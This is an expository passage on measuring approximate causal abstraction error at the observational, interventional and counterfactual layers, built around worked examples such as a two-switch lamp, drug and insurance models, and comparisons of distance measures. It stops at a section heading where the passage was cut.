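# Measuring approximate causal abstraction error at the observational, interventional and counterfactual layers

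## Causal models, abstraction maps and three kinds of causal question

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model can replace a more detailed one. The detailed, low-level model may describe an economy purchase by purchase or a neural network neuron by neuron. The high-level model has fewer and coarser variables, such as gross domestic product, and is meant to summarise the low-level one. Because a summary omits detail, the two models often don't match exactly, and researchers measure the mismatch as the abstraction error. Its size depends on the kind of causal question the models are used to answer.

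An explanation can predict everything a system does in ordinary use and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed one of its parts. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures, each of three coloured handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures, so the explanation "the output depends on the shapes of the digits" fitted every observation. But when the team edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the labels implied by the shapes on 26% of the edits. Labels based on hue disagree with the shape-based labels equally often, as one would expect if the networks had learned to rely on hue. More pictures of the original kind would not have revealed this, because they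 never contain the combinations that the edits create.

Suppose an evaluator tests the shape explanation on nine ordinary pictures for every edited one and reports a single fidelity score of 97.4%. A reader cannot tell from this score that every failure occurred on an edited picture. The same problem arises with language models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point to linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept off a network's internal activations. A probe can be highly accurate even when pushing the activations along its direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

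### Structural causal models and interventions

Researchers usually describe a causal system with a structural causal model (SCM), a framework developed by Judea Pearl. An SCM has four parts: endogenous variables **V**, whose values are determined within the model; exogenous variables **U**, background noise determined outside it; a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from other endogenous variables and noise; and a probability distribution over **U**. No variable may depend on itself, directly or through other variables, so the values of **U** determine the values of **V**. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those whose functions use it gives a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

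*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with two dice. The dice values, U1 and U2, are the noise, and the endogenous variables are their sum, X = U1 + U2, and their difference, Y = U1 − U2. A neural network has the same structure: its activations are the endogenous variables, its weights fix the functions, and the choice of input supplies the randomness.

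A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise distribution unchanged. In the dice game, do(sum = 2) means reporting a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. This doesn't affect the dice, so the difference is still zero with probability 1/6. If we instead observe a true sum of 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is zero with probability 1.

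### Three causal layers

Pearl's causal hierarchy divides questions about an SCM into three classes: observational (L1), interventional (L2) and counterfactual (L3). The table's drug questions follow a worked example by Bareinboim and colleagues, and its questions about a language model that refuses harmful requests follow Joshi and colleagues.

| Layer | A question about a drug | A question about refusal |
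|---|---|---|
| L1, observational | How many of the patients who take it survive? | Do certain activations go along with refusals? |
| L2, interventional | How many would survive if everybody had to take it? | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? |
| L3, counterfactual | Would the patients who went without it and died have lived with it? | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, which change would have produced a refusal? |

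The drug example shows how much the three answers can differ within one model. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every non-resistant patient who takes it. Doctors mostly prescribe it for hypertension, which only resistant patients have in this model. At L1 the drug looks excellent because most of those who take it are resistant, and 74% of them survive, against 32% of those who do not take it. At L2 the drug looks harmful, since 25% would survive if a health official gave it to everybody and 40% would survive if nobody got it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) produces a similar reversal with a single hidden variable, the patient's age.

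The L3 question asks how likely patients who did not take the drug and died would have been to survive if they had taken it, written P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). The answer is about 2.2%, the share of resistant patients in that group. No trial could have measured this, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have died. Networks are easier to study because anyone with access to the weights can rerun the same prompt with a different activation. According to Joshi and colleagues, the result holds for that run but does not carry over to other inputs without a structural model.

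Higher layers determine lower ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) defines a counterfactual distribution as a joint distribution over the results of several interventions that share the same noise. Marginalizing out the results of all but one intervention gives an L2 answer. If the remaining intervention is the empty one, which sets nothing, the result is an L1 answer.

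Lower-layer answers do not determine higher-layer ones, as an example in the same paper shows. X is a fair coin, and a second fair coin decides whether Y copies X or takes the opposite value. Y is 1 half the time whether one observes X or sets it, so the first two layers give no sign that X affects Y. A model in which Y depended only on a separate fair coin would give the same L1 and L2 answers. Yet in the original model, changing X while holding the second coin fixed always changes Y. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that lower-layer data almost always leave higher-layer answers undetermined.

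In machine learning, "layer" also has an unrelated meaning, a stage of computation in a neural network. Joshi and colleagues use both meanings in one paper, with L for the number of network layers and L1 to L3 for the layers of the causal hierarchy. Reading a probe off the twentieth network layer gives L1 evidence, while overwriting the activations in that same network layer and counting refusals gives L2 evidence. Below, "layer" on its own always means a layer of the causal hierarchy.

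### Abstraction maps, realisations and cluster DAGs

An abstraction map connects the low-level model to the high-level one. It first sorts the low-level variables into groups, one for each high-level variable, and may leave some variables out. It then maps each joint setting of a group to one value of the corresponding high-level variable. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) gives the example of a forest survey that counts each subspecies of deer when only the total number of deer is needed.

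*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a fuller example. A nutrition study records the restaurant, the dish, the carbohydrate C, fat F and protein P in the dish, and the customer's body mass index. The map drops the restaurant, leaves the dish and the body mass index unchanged, and converts the three nutrients into calories, Z = 4C + 9F + 4P. The formula is a translation, not a causal claim, because the nutrients make up the calories rather than causing them in the way that a diet causes weight gain.

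A realisation of a high-level value is any low-level setting that the map sends to it. A meal of only five grams of carbohydrate is a realisation of Z = 20, and so is a meal of only five grams of protein. Much of the difficulty with approximate abstraction arises because a high-level value can have several realisations. Setting Z to 20 in the low-level model requires choosing a meal, and if protein and carbohydrate affect the body differently, the outcome depends on that choice.

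A cluster DAG uses only the first of the two steps. Its nodes are groups of low-level variables, and it has an arrow from one group to another whenever some variable in the first has an arrow to some variable in the second. In the nutrition study, a single arrow from fat to body mass index creates an arrow from the nutrient cluster to body mass index. The clusters must not form a cycle. If A affects B and B affects C, then grouping A and C would create arrows in both directions between that cluster and B. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, 2025) develops a causal calculus that does not need this restriction.

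Clustering variables does not merge their values. In *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (2026), a cluster becomes a single variable whose value is the full list of its members' values. In *From Local to Cluster* (2026), an intervention on a cluster sets all of its members at once, so there is no choice of realisation to make. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, therefore match cluster DAGs with abstraction maps that translate values one to one. They also cite an earlier theorem by Anand and colleagues that, for any cluster DAG, some high-level model over the clusters matches the low-level model under interventions. Grouping variables in this way therefore need not reduce accuracy, although merging their values can.

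### Consistency as two routes to one answer

An abstraction map gives two ways to answer a question. One is to compute the answer in the low-level model and translate the resulting distribution into high-level terms. The other is to translate the question first and compute the answer in the high-level model. The high-level model is consistent at a layer if both methods give the same distribution for every question at that layer that the map can translate. For L2, Schooltink and Zennaro require that intervening and then abstracting give the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

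A high-level model can be consistent with the low-level model at one layer but not at the next. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug that patients take in two doses, a month apart. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and the two doses together help only the wealthy, who have better nutrition and care. The abstraction map leaves out wealth and merges the doses into one variable, treatment, which is 1 only for patients who took both. In the low-level model, about 85.3% of the patients who took both doses recover. Xia and Bareinboim's high-level model reproduces this figure and every other observational one, so it is consistent at L1. If everyone is made to take both doses, however, the low-level recovery rate is 50%, because half the population is not wealthy. The high-level model still gives 85.3%, because it has no variable that could represent the difference between choosing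 the treatment and being made to take it.

When the routes disagree, one needs a measure of how much. Schooltink and Zennaro leave the choice of measure open, and it does affect the result. The easiest to compute by hand is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

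where the sum runs over all outcomes y. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For a variable with only two values it is just the difference in the probability of either one. The dice give a case with more values. After an honest report that the sum is 2, all the probability lies on a difference of zero; after a false report, only 1/6 of it does. The event that separates the two distributions best is "the difference is zero", and the total variation distance between them is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6.

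### Two switches and a lamp

A system with two switches and a lamp is small enough to work through at all three layers. In the low-level model, switches X1 and X2 are independent and each is on half the time. The lamp Y is on when both switches are on, and off when both are off or only X2 is on. When only X1 is on, a noise variable N turns the lamp on with probability 0.1.

The high-level model keeps the lamp and X′, the number of switches that are on. X′ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The lamp is off when X′ = 0 and on when X′ = 2. When X′ = 1, a single noise variable N′ determines whether the lamp comes on, which it does with probability 0.05.

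| X1 | X2 | How often | Lamp on, low-level model | X′ | Lamp on, high-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1/4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| off | on | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| on | on | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The values X′ = 0 and X′ = 2 have one realisation each, while X′ = 1 has two that behave differently. The figure of 0.05 is the average of 0.1 and 0, weighted equally because the two realisations are equally common when no one intervenes on the switches. A cluster DAG would put X1 and X2 into one node with an arrow to Y, and that node would have four possible values, whereas X′ has three.

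The L1 question is how often the lamp is on when exactly one switch is on. The L2 question is how often it would be on if somebody set the switches so that exactly one was on. The L3 question is whether the lamp, which was lit just now with both switches on, would have been lit with only one of them on. The high-level model is enough to answer all three. The low-level model is enough to answer the first, but the other two also require specifying which switch is on.

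## How the error is defined at each causal layer

Schooltink and Zennaro turned the comparison of the two routes into a formula. For layer i, where i is 1 or 2, the error of an abstraction map α is

e_i(α) = max over **X**, **Y** of D( P_high(**Y** | α[L_i(φ⁻¹(**X**))]), α[P_low(φ⁻¹(**Y**) | L_i(φ⁻¹(**X**)))] ).

**X** is the set of high-level variables that a question starts from, and **Y** is the set it is about. The function φ assigns low-level variables to high-level ones, so φ⁻¹(**X**) is the set of low-level variables assigned to those in **X**. In the lamp example, φ⁻¹(X′) is the pair of switches. L_i is the operation performed on φ⁻¹(**X**), which is observation when i = 1, giving an ordinary conditional probability, and intervention when i = 2.

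The map α appears in two places. Inside the first distribution, it translates the query, so that "X1 on, X2 off" becomes X′ = 1, and the high-level model then produces the result. In front of the second distribution, it translates the low-level model's result by adding up the probabilities of all the low-level outcomes that share a high-level value. D measures how far apart the two results are. Schooltink and Zennaro allow any distance or divergence. Unlike a distance, a divergence may change when its two arguments are swapped, so their order in the formula can matter. Total variation distance, used below, is the same in either order.

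The maximum makes this a worst-case error. In the nutrition study, for example, if a high-level model were exactly right about how the dish affects calories but wrong about how calories affect body mass index, its error would be the size of the second mistake. However, the maximum is over sets of variables, and P(**Y** | do(**X**)) is a family of distributions, one for each value of **X**. The formula does not specify how to combine them. The calculations below use the value of **X** that gives the largest error, which is consistent with the rest of the definition.

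In the two-dose cancer drug example, the high-level model has an L1 error of 0 and an L2 error of about 0.353, the difference between its recovery rate of 85.3% and the correct 50% when everyone has to take both doses. The abstraction map does not cause this error. Xia and Bareinboim built a second high-level model with the same two variables, treatment and recovery, in which the background factor behind wealth remains as noise that influences both. That model gives the correct 50% and has an error of 0 at all three layers.

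Schooltink and Zennaro's 2024 paper covers only L1 and L2. When Schooltink and Zennaro restated the formula in 2026, they again left L3 out.

### The lamp at L1 and L2

When exactly one switch is observed to be on, the probability that the lamp is on is 0.05 in both models. The lamp's probabilities also match for X′ = 0 and X′ = 2. Since X′ has the same distribution in both models, its distribution given the lamp's state matches too, so the L1 error is 0.

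Now suppose an intervention sets the switches so that exactly one is on. The lamp comes on with probability 0.1 if that switch is X1 and never if it is X2. The high-level model gives 0.05 in both cases, so the distance is 0.05 for either realisation. Intervening on the lamp does not affect the switches in either model and adds no error, so the L2 error is 0.05.

No other high-level model with these variables could have a smaller worst-case error. Any such model must assign a single probability p for the lamp under do(X′ = 1), and every p is at least 0.05 away from either 0 or 0.1. In general, if two realisations of a value lead to answers a distance d apart, the triangle inequality implies that the worst-case L2 error is at least d/2.

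A health example from Xia and Bareinboim has a much wider gap. Two kinds of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, are each high (1) or low (0), and in their model LDL causes heart disease unless HDL is also high. A data scientist adds the two to get total cholesterol, so a total of 1 has two realisations. Setting LDL high and HDL low gives a 0.9 probability of heart disease, and the reverse gives 0.1. Any model of total cholesterol must therefore have an L2 error of at least 0.4. Subtracting HDL from LDL instead removes the problem, because settings with the same difference have the same effect on heart disease.

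Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition requires that if the map sends two low-level settings to the same high-level value, those settings have the same high-level effects for every value of the noise. They proved that a high-level model consistent at L3 exists exactly when the low-level model, or another with the same answers at all three layers, satisfies this condition. The lamp violates the condition only when the noise variable N is on, which happens a tenth of the time. When N is off, the lamp stays dark with either switch alone.

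### A high-level value or one of its realisations

We got an L1 error of 0 by conditioning on X′ = 1, which combines the two realisations. But the formula starts from an operation on φ⁻¹(X′), the switches themselves, and an observer who looks at the switches sees which one is on. If it is X1, the low-level probability is 0.1 and the high-level probability is still 0.05, so on this reading the L1 error is 0.05.

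Schooltink and Zennaro's definition does not specify which reading is meant. Their proof that consistency at L2 implies consistency at L1 uses the first, since it conditions on the whole set of realisations at once. The first reading is sensible if the high-level model only has to describe its own variables correctly. The second suits someone who can see the low-level details but wants to make predictions with the simpler model, because those predictions would be wrong in particular cases.

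At L2, a high-level intervention needs a definite realisation, which can be chosen at random. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) give each realisation the probability it would have had without the intervention, conditional on the high-level variable taking the chosen value and on the variables that influence it.

Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Both companies approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3 but only 10% under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, and a data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. Among customers with cheap plans, 80% have plan 1 at the first company, compared with 20% at the second. Assigning a customer a cheap plan therefore means an 80% chance of plan 1 at the first company, where the approval rate is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74. At the second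 company, the approval rate is 0.26.

A high-level model that gives exactly these two rates has no L2 error when compared with the lottery. But for a customer of the first company who gets plan 2, the approval rate is 0.1 while the model gives 0.74, an error of 0.64. This is larger than the 0.4 that the triangle inequality makes unavoidable, because the natural weights put the high-level answer closer to the rate for the more common plan. In the lamp example the two realisations are equally common, so their average is also the midpoint, and comparing with the lottery reduces the L2 error from 0.05 to 0 without any change to the model.

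The relevant L2 error depends on who will carry out the intervention. The lottery is reasonable when a policy specifies only "cheap plan" and customers will end up with particular plans in the usual proportions. If somebody can choose the plan and might choose the rare one, the error for single realisations is safer to use.

### Consistency at L3

Xia and Bareinboim define consistency for one counterfactual question at a time. A question specifies several interventions and an outcome for each, and its answer is the probability that all the outcomes would occur together. Translating every intervention and outcome gives the high-level version of the question. The high-level model is consistent for that question if its probability equals the low-level probability, summed over every low-level realisation of the outcomes. It is consistent at L3 if this holds for every question the map can translate.

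Some low-level questions cannot be translated into high-level ones. In the nutrition study, the high-level model cannot represent a question about a meal with five grams of carbohydrate, because the map merges carbohydrate with fat and protein. The high-level model of the lamp also cannot represent the question of what would happen if X1 were on and X2 were left to chance.

The map can, however, translate a question that combines the two realisations of X′ = 1, namely how likely it is that the lamp would light with X1 alone and would stay dark with X2 alone. In the low-level model this happens whenever N is on, so the probability is 0.1. The map translates both interventions to do(X′ = 1), so the high-level question is how likely the lamp is to be both lit and dark under the same intervention with the same noise, which has probability 0. The high-level model is not consistent for this question,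 and therefore not at L3.

The 2025 lottery approach addresses this failure only for questions in which each intervention stands for a lottery. Xia and Bareinboim give an algorithm that builds a high-level model from the low-level one, and they prove that, with interventions read this way, the result is consistent for every high-level counterfactual question, even when the abstract invariance condition fails. The algorithm stores the information that the map discards in an extra noise variable, which in the insurance example records which of the two cheap plans a customer has. The guarantee does not cover a comparison of X1 alone with X2 alone, because do(X′ = 1) stands for the same lottery both times. The theorem is therefore a good reason to trust the model on questions about lotteries, but not on what would have happened under the other realisation.

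In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate these definitions in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. Their central condition is again that the two routes agree. They distinguish two ways of matching low-level queries with high-level ones.

A downward abstraction matches a high-level query whose values are left blank, such as "set X′ and look at the lamp", with a low-level query, "set both switches and look at the lamp". The condition must hold for each choice of values separately, without averaging. An upward abstraction matches a specific low-level query, such as turning on X1 and turning off X2, with a high-level one. Lorenz and Tull showed that Xia and Bareinboim's question-by-question consistency is an upward abstraction for counterfactual queries. The lamp fails both tests because the low-level route gives 0.1 for X1 alone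 and the high-level route gives 0.05.

None of these definitions gives a graded L3 error. They all require exact equality, so a discrepancy of one in a million counts as a failure just as a discrepancy of 0.9 does.

### A graded error for counterfactuals

It is not hard to extend Schooltink and Zennaro's formula to L3 using Xia and Bareinboim's questions. The extension that follows is a construction made for this purpose, not a published definition. Let a question consist of low-level interventions x₁, …, x_k, each of which may be empty, together with a set of high-level variables **Y**_j to look at under each x_j. Write **Y**[x] for the values that **Y** would take under do(x). Then

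e₃(α) = max over questions of D( P_high(**Y**₁[α(x₁)], …, **Y**_k[α(x_k)]), α[P_low(φ⁻¹(**Y**₁)[x₁], …, φ⁻¹(**Y**_k)[x_k])] ).

With a single intervention (k = 1), this error compares the same distributions as the L2 error does, one realisation at a time. If that intervention is empty, the error compares the two observational distributions.

However, people who ask counterfactual questions usually know what happened in one situation and want to know about another. This suggests a second version of the error, in which one of the outcomes serves as evidence. D then compares the two models' distributions over the remaining outcomes, conditional on that evidence. The maximum runs over questions and over all evidence that is possible in both models.

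The question for the lamp is this. X1 alone was on and the lamp lit. Would it have lit with X2 alone? One can work out the low-level answer in three steps:

1. Use the evidence to find the noise. With X1 alone, the lamp lights only if N is on, so N was on.
2. Change the switches so that X2 alone is on, and leave N as it was.
3. Compute the lamp. With X2 alone it stays dark whatever N is.

So the low-level answer is no with probability 1. In the high-level model, the same evidence is that X′ was 1 and the lamp lit, so N′ was on. Changing the switches leaves X′ at 1 and N′ on, so the lamp lights again and the high-level answer is yes with probability 1. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so the L3 error is 1.

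Adjusting the 0.05 would not change the answer as long as the high-level lamp has some chance of lighting when X′ = 1, which makes the evidence possible. The answer is still yes because the high-level question asks what would have happened if X′ had been what it already was. Only an abstraction map that separates the two switches could give a different answer.

Other counterfactual questions about the same models produce much smaller errors. Suppose X2 alone was on and the lamp stayed dark, and the question is whether it would have lit with X1 alone. In the low-level model, a dark lamp with X2 alone gives no information about N, so the probability is 0.1. In the high-level model, it implies that N′ was off, so the probability is 0 and the error is 0.1. If the evidence is only that exactly one switch was on and the lamp was dark, the low-level probability falls to 0.025/0.475, or about 0.053,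 because the lamp might have been dark because X1 was on and N was off. The choice between a high-level value and one of its realisations therefore matters for the evidence in an L3 question, as it does for the condition in an L1 question.

### Joint or conditional distributions

The L3 error for the lamp is very different when we compare joint distributions over two outcomes: whether the lamp would light with X1 alone and whether it would light with X2 alone.

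| With X1 alone | With X2 alone | Low-level probability | High-level probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| lit | lit | 0 | 0.05 |
| lit | dark | 0.1 | 0 |
| dark | lit | 0 | 0 |
| dark | dark | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The total variation distance is ½ · (0.05 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.1. Adding more outcomes to the question could not increase it, because the lamp behaves identically in the two models under every setting of the switches when N and N′ are off, which has a probability of at least 90% in each model. So the worst-case L3 error is 0.1 for joint distributions and 1 for conditional ones.

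Both figures are correct. The models disagree completely about the cases in which X1 alone would light the lamp, but those cases are rare. A joint distance weights the disagreement by its probability, while conditioning rescales the rare cases so that their probabilities sum to 1. If two joint distributions are a total variation distance δ apart, and the evidence has probability a in one of them, the conditional distributions can differ by at most δ/a. Here δ and a are both 0.1, so the bound is 1, and the conditional distance reaches it.

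The same choice exists at L1, where Schooltink and Zennaro use conditional distributions. In a cruder high-level model, the lamp never lights when X′ = 1. This model's error is 0.05 conditional on X′ = 1, but only 0.025 in the joint distribution of X′ and the lamp, because X′ is 1 half the time. At L2 the difference disappears for simple questions, because the intervention sets X′ to 1 with certainty and there is nothing to rescale. The difference returns when a question also conditions on something observed after the intervention.

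For an exact definition like Xia and Bareinboim's, it hardly matters whether one compares joint or conditional distributions, because if all the joint probabilities match, so do all the conditional ones that are defined. The choice matters only for a graded error. The conditional version suits questions about a single case, such as whether this lamp would have lit or this patient would have survived, because it doesn't discount an error when similar cases are rare. The joint version suits questions about a whole population. It also includes mismatches in whether the evidence can occur at all, which the conditional version has to leave out. For example, the lamp sometimes lights when only X2 is on in the high-level model but never does in the low-level model, so probabilities conditional on that evidence are undefined in the low-level model and can't be compared.

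The numbers for the two-switch example are as follows. In every row but the last, they are probabilities that the lamp is lit.

| Question | Low-level model | High-level model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: exactly one switch is on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| L1: X1 alone is on | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L2: set X1 alone on | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L2: set X2 alone on | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L2: set one switch on, by lottery | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
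| L3: lit with X1 alone; what if X2 alone? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L3: both outcomes jointly | see above | see above | 0.1 |

### What a causal graph can settle

All these errors require probabilities, but two causal graphs can be checked for compatibility without them. Schooltink and Zennaro call this graphical consistency. The check uses the equalities and inequalities between distributions that each graph implies. For example, a graph with a single arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause implies P(X | Y) ≠ P(X), an L1 constraint, because X and Y are dependent, assuming that effects do not happen to cancel out. It also implies P(Y | X) = P(Y | do(X)), an L2 constraint, because nothing else connects the two variables.

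Two graphs are graphically consistent at a layer if the low-level graph implies every constraint that the high-level graph implies at that layer, once each high-level variable is replaced by its group of low-level variables. The low-level graph may also imply other constraints, such as those among the members of one group, which the high-level graph cannot express.

A cluster DAG passes this test at L2 by construction. When the map leaves variables out, Schooltink and Zennaro use an extension, the partial cluster DAG. In their example, smoking and air pollution both lead to tar deposits in the lungs, which cause cancer and shortness of breath, and nobody can measure the tar. An ordinary cluster DAG would have to group tar with one of the other four variables. The partial cluster DAG omits tar and has an arrow from each cause to each illness, plus a two-headed arrow between the illnesses to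 mark their hidden common cause.

In the two-dose drug example, such a test can catch a missing two-headed arrow. Leaving out wealth should produce one between treatment and recovery, because the same background factor influences both, but the high-level model that gave 85.3% has only a plain arrow from treatment to recovery. Its graph therefore implies that recovery rates are the same whether patients choose the treatment or have to take it, which the low-level graph does not imply. One can find this fault without knowing any recovery rates, but cannot tell from the graphs whether the resulting error is 0.353 or 0.001.

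The lamp example passes the same test but still has an L2 error. Both graphs correctly show that the lamp depends on the switches and that nothing else connects them. The error arises because the map merges two switch positions with different effects, and a graph of variables doesn't show which values were merged.

A correct graph does not determine the model's probabilities, even when no values are merged. Suppose the high-level model keeps all four positions of the switches as separate values of one cluster variable and is right about the lamp in three of them. For the fourth, X1 alone, it gives some probability p. Its graph is the correct cluster DAG and every constraint holds whatever p is, but its L2 error is |p − 0.1|, which is 0 for p = 0.1 and 0.9 for p = 1. Schooltink and Zennaro point out that a cluster DAG describes all models that share its structure. Equalities within each of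 those models carry over to the low-level model, but a high-level probability need not equal its low-level counterpart. The theorem by Anand and colleagues guarantees only that a matching model exists.

A model can have zero error and fail the graphical test, so graphical consistency isn't a weaker form of zero error either. In another example from Schooltink and Zennaro, X is 1 or 2, Z is an odd number, and Y is their product. The abstraction map leaves X and Z unchanged and keeps only whether Y is even or odd. Since Z is always odd, whether Y is even or odd depends only on X. The high-level model therefore needs no arrow from Z to Y, and it matches the low-level model under every intervention. Yet its graph implies that Z and Y are independent, and in the low-level model they are not. Schooltink and Zennaro proved that zero L2 error guarantees graphical consistency when the map translates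 values one to one.

Merging values can also make an extra arrow necessary. In the insurance example, the company affects approval only through the plan, so the ordinary cluster DAG has no arrow from company to approval. This implies that the company makes no difference to approval once somebody sets the price category. But under the lottery, the approval rate for a cheap plan is 0.74 with one company and 0.26 with the other. Xia and Bareinboim therefore add an arrow from company to approval and prove that a cluster DAG with such additions captures exactly the constraints that hold between the high-level variables.

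## Choosing a distance and combining errors over interventions

An error measure needs a distance between two answers and a rule for combining the distances from many questions. The calculations so far have used total variation distance and combined the distances by taking their maximum. Other choices can change which high-level model has the smallest error, and some can reduce an error almost to zero without changing either model.

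### Four more ways to compare two answers

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log₂(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y that are possible under P. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the outcome is under P than under Q. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result. The divergence is infinite if P gives any probability at all to an outcome that is impossible under Q.

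The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

d_JS(P, Q) = √(½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M)).

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance ranges from 0 to 1. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, explain its square, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with a coin toss. A fair coin decides whether to draw an outcome from P or from Q, and the divergence is the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about how the coin landed.

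To use Wasserstein distance, we first choose how far apart any two outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is then the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. Suppose a meal has exactly 500 calories, one model always predicts 501, and another always predicts 2,000. Both models have a total variation distance of 1 from the truth, because neither ever predicts the right number. Their Wasserstein distances from the truth are 1 calorie and 1,500 calories.

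The last measure, 0–1 disagreement, compares single outputs rather than distributions. It is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they are the same, so its mean over many runs is the share of runs on which the models differ. Computing it requires pairing each run of one model with a run of the other. For a neural network and its high-level model, the shared input determines the pairing. For the lamp, nothing connects the noise variables N and N′, so the result depends on how they are matched. With only X1 on, the mean disagreement is 0.05 if N′ is on only when N is on, and 0.15 if the two are never on together.

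Total variation distance is the smallest probability of disagreement that any matching of the two models' outputs can achieve. It can therefore be 0 even when the models disagree on every run, for example when one outputs the result of a fair coin toss and the other outputs the opposite.

The lamp's two L2 mismatches, 0.1 against 0.05 with X1 alone and 0 against 0.05 with X2 alone, show how the measures differ.

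| Measure | X1 alone | X2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein distance, with lit and dark one unit apart | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| KL(low-level‖high-level), in bits | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| KL(high-level‖low-level), in bits | 0.02 | infinite |
| Mean 0–1 disagreement | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

The coin toss explains why the Jensen-Shannon distance is larger for X2 alone. A lamp that lights with X2 alone can only have come from the high-level model. With X1 alone, a lit lamp is only twice as likely to have come from the low-level model as from the high-level one, so it is weaker evidence of which model produced it.

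The choice of distance also affects which high-level model is best. Under total variation distance, the best single probability that the lamp lights when X′ = 1 was 0.05, halfway between the two realisations. Under Jensen-Shannon distance, the best value is about 0.03, at a distance of about 0.12 from each realisation. Under KL(high-level‖low-level), it is 0, because any other value makes the error infinite. This KL measure would suit an application where a model must never predict an impossible event, but it cannot rank models that do. A high-level lamp that lights 5% of the time with X2 alone gets the same infinite error as one that lights 90% of the time.

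A threshold chosen for one distance can't be reused for another either. For a total variation distance of t, the base-2 Jensen-Shannon distance can lie anywhere between about 0.85t and √t. With a threshold of 0.1, both lamp mismatches are within the threshold under total variation distance, but only one is under Jensen-Shannon distance.

Researchers disagree about whether to choose a distance between outcomes. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) leaves the choice to the user. A user who cares about predictions of height but not of gender can give gender a weight of zero. Rischel and Weichwald object that this requires deciding how important the high-level variables are before knowing whether they are any good. They add that someone who knows the task well enough to choose the weights could instead test how well the model does on it.

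Their objection is strongest when the outcomes are categories, such as an image classifier's labels, which have no natural distance between them. It is weaker for numerical outcomes such as calories or temperatures, where treating an error of one unit the same as an error of a thousand is also a choice, and usually a bad one.

### Triangle inequality and dropped variables

A distance obeys the triangle inequality if going directly from P to R is never longer than going through any third distribution Q. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distance all obey it, so the lower bound of d/2 on the worst-case L2 error holds for each of them.

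Kullback-Leibler divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the error of a chain of abstractions can exceed the sum of the errors of its steps. Rischel and Weichwald give an example in which two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and another then removes the influence of the first. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 between the original model and the final one. Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so errors at most add up. In the same example, the distances are 0.2 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 between the original model and the final one.

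For comparing causal layers, it matters more that the distance between two models' joint distributions cannot grow when the same variable is dropped from both. Total variation distance has this property because every event about the remaining variables is also an event about the full set, so the maximum difference in probability is taken over fewer events. Kullback-Leibler divergence also has this property, and Rischel and Weichwald prove that Jensen-Shannon distance does too.

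Wasserstein distance has this property only if dropping a variable never moves two outcomes farther apart. This condition can fail if the distance between outcomes is the share of variables on which they differ. For example, if a model of two variables is always right about one and always wrong about the other, its distance from the truth is 0.5. Dropping the variable it gets right raises the distance to 1.

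Dropping all but one of the outcomes in an L3 joint distribution leaves an L2 distribution. With total variation distance, the L2 mismatch for an intervention therefore cannot exceed the mismatch of any L3 joint distribution that includes it. For the lamp, the L2 mismatch was 0.05 and the L3 mismatch was 0.1. With a distance that can grow when outcomes are dropped, the L2 figure might be larger only because the same mistake is spread over more variables at L3. The bound does not apply to conditional distributions, because conditioning can increase any of these distances, as it did when the lamp's L3 error rose from 0.1 to 1.

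### The largest error

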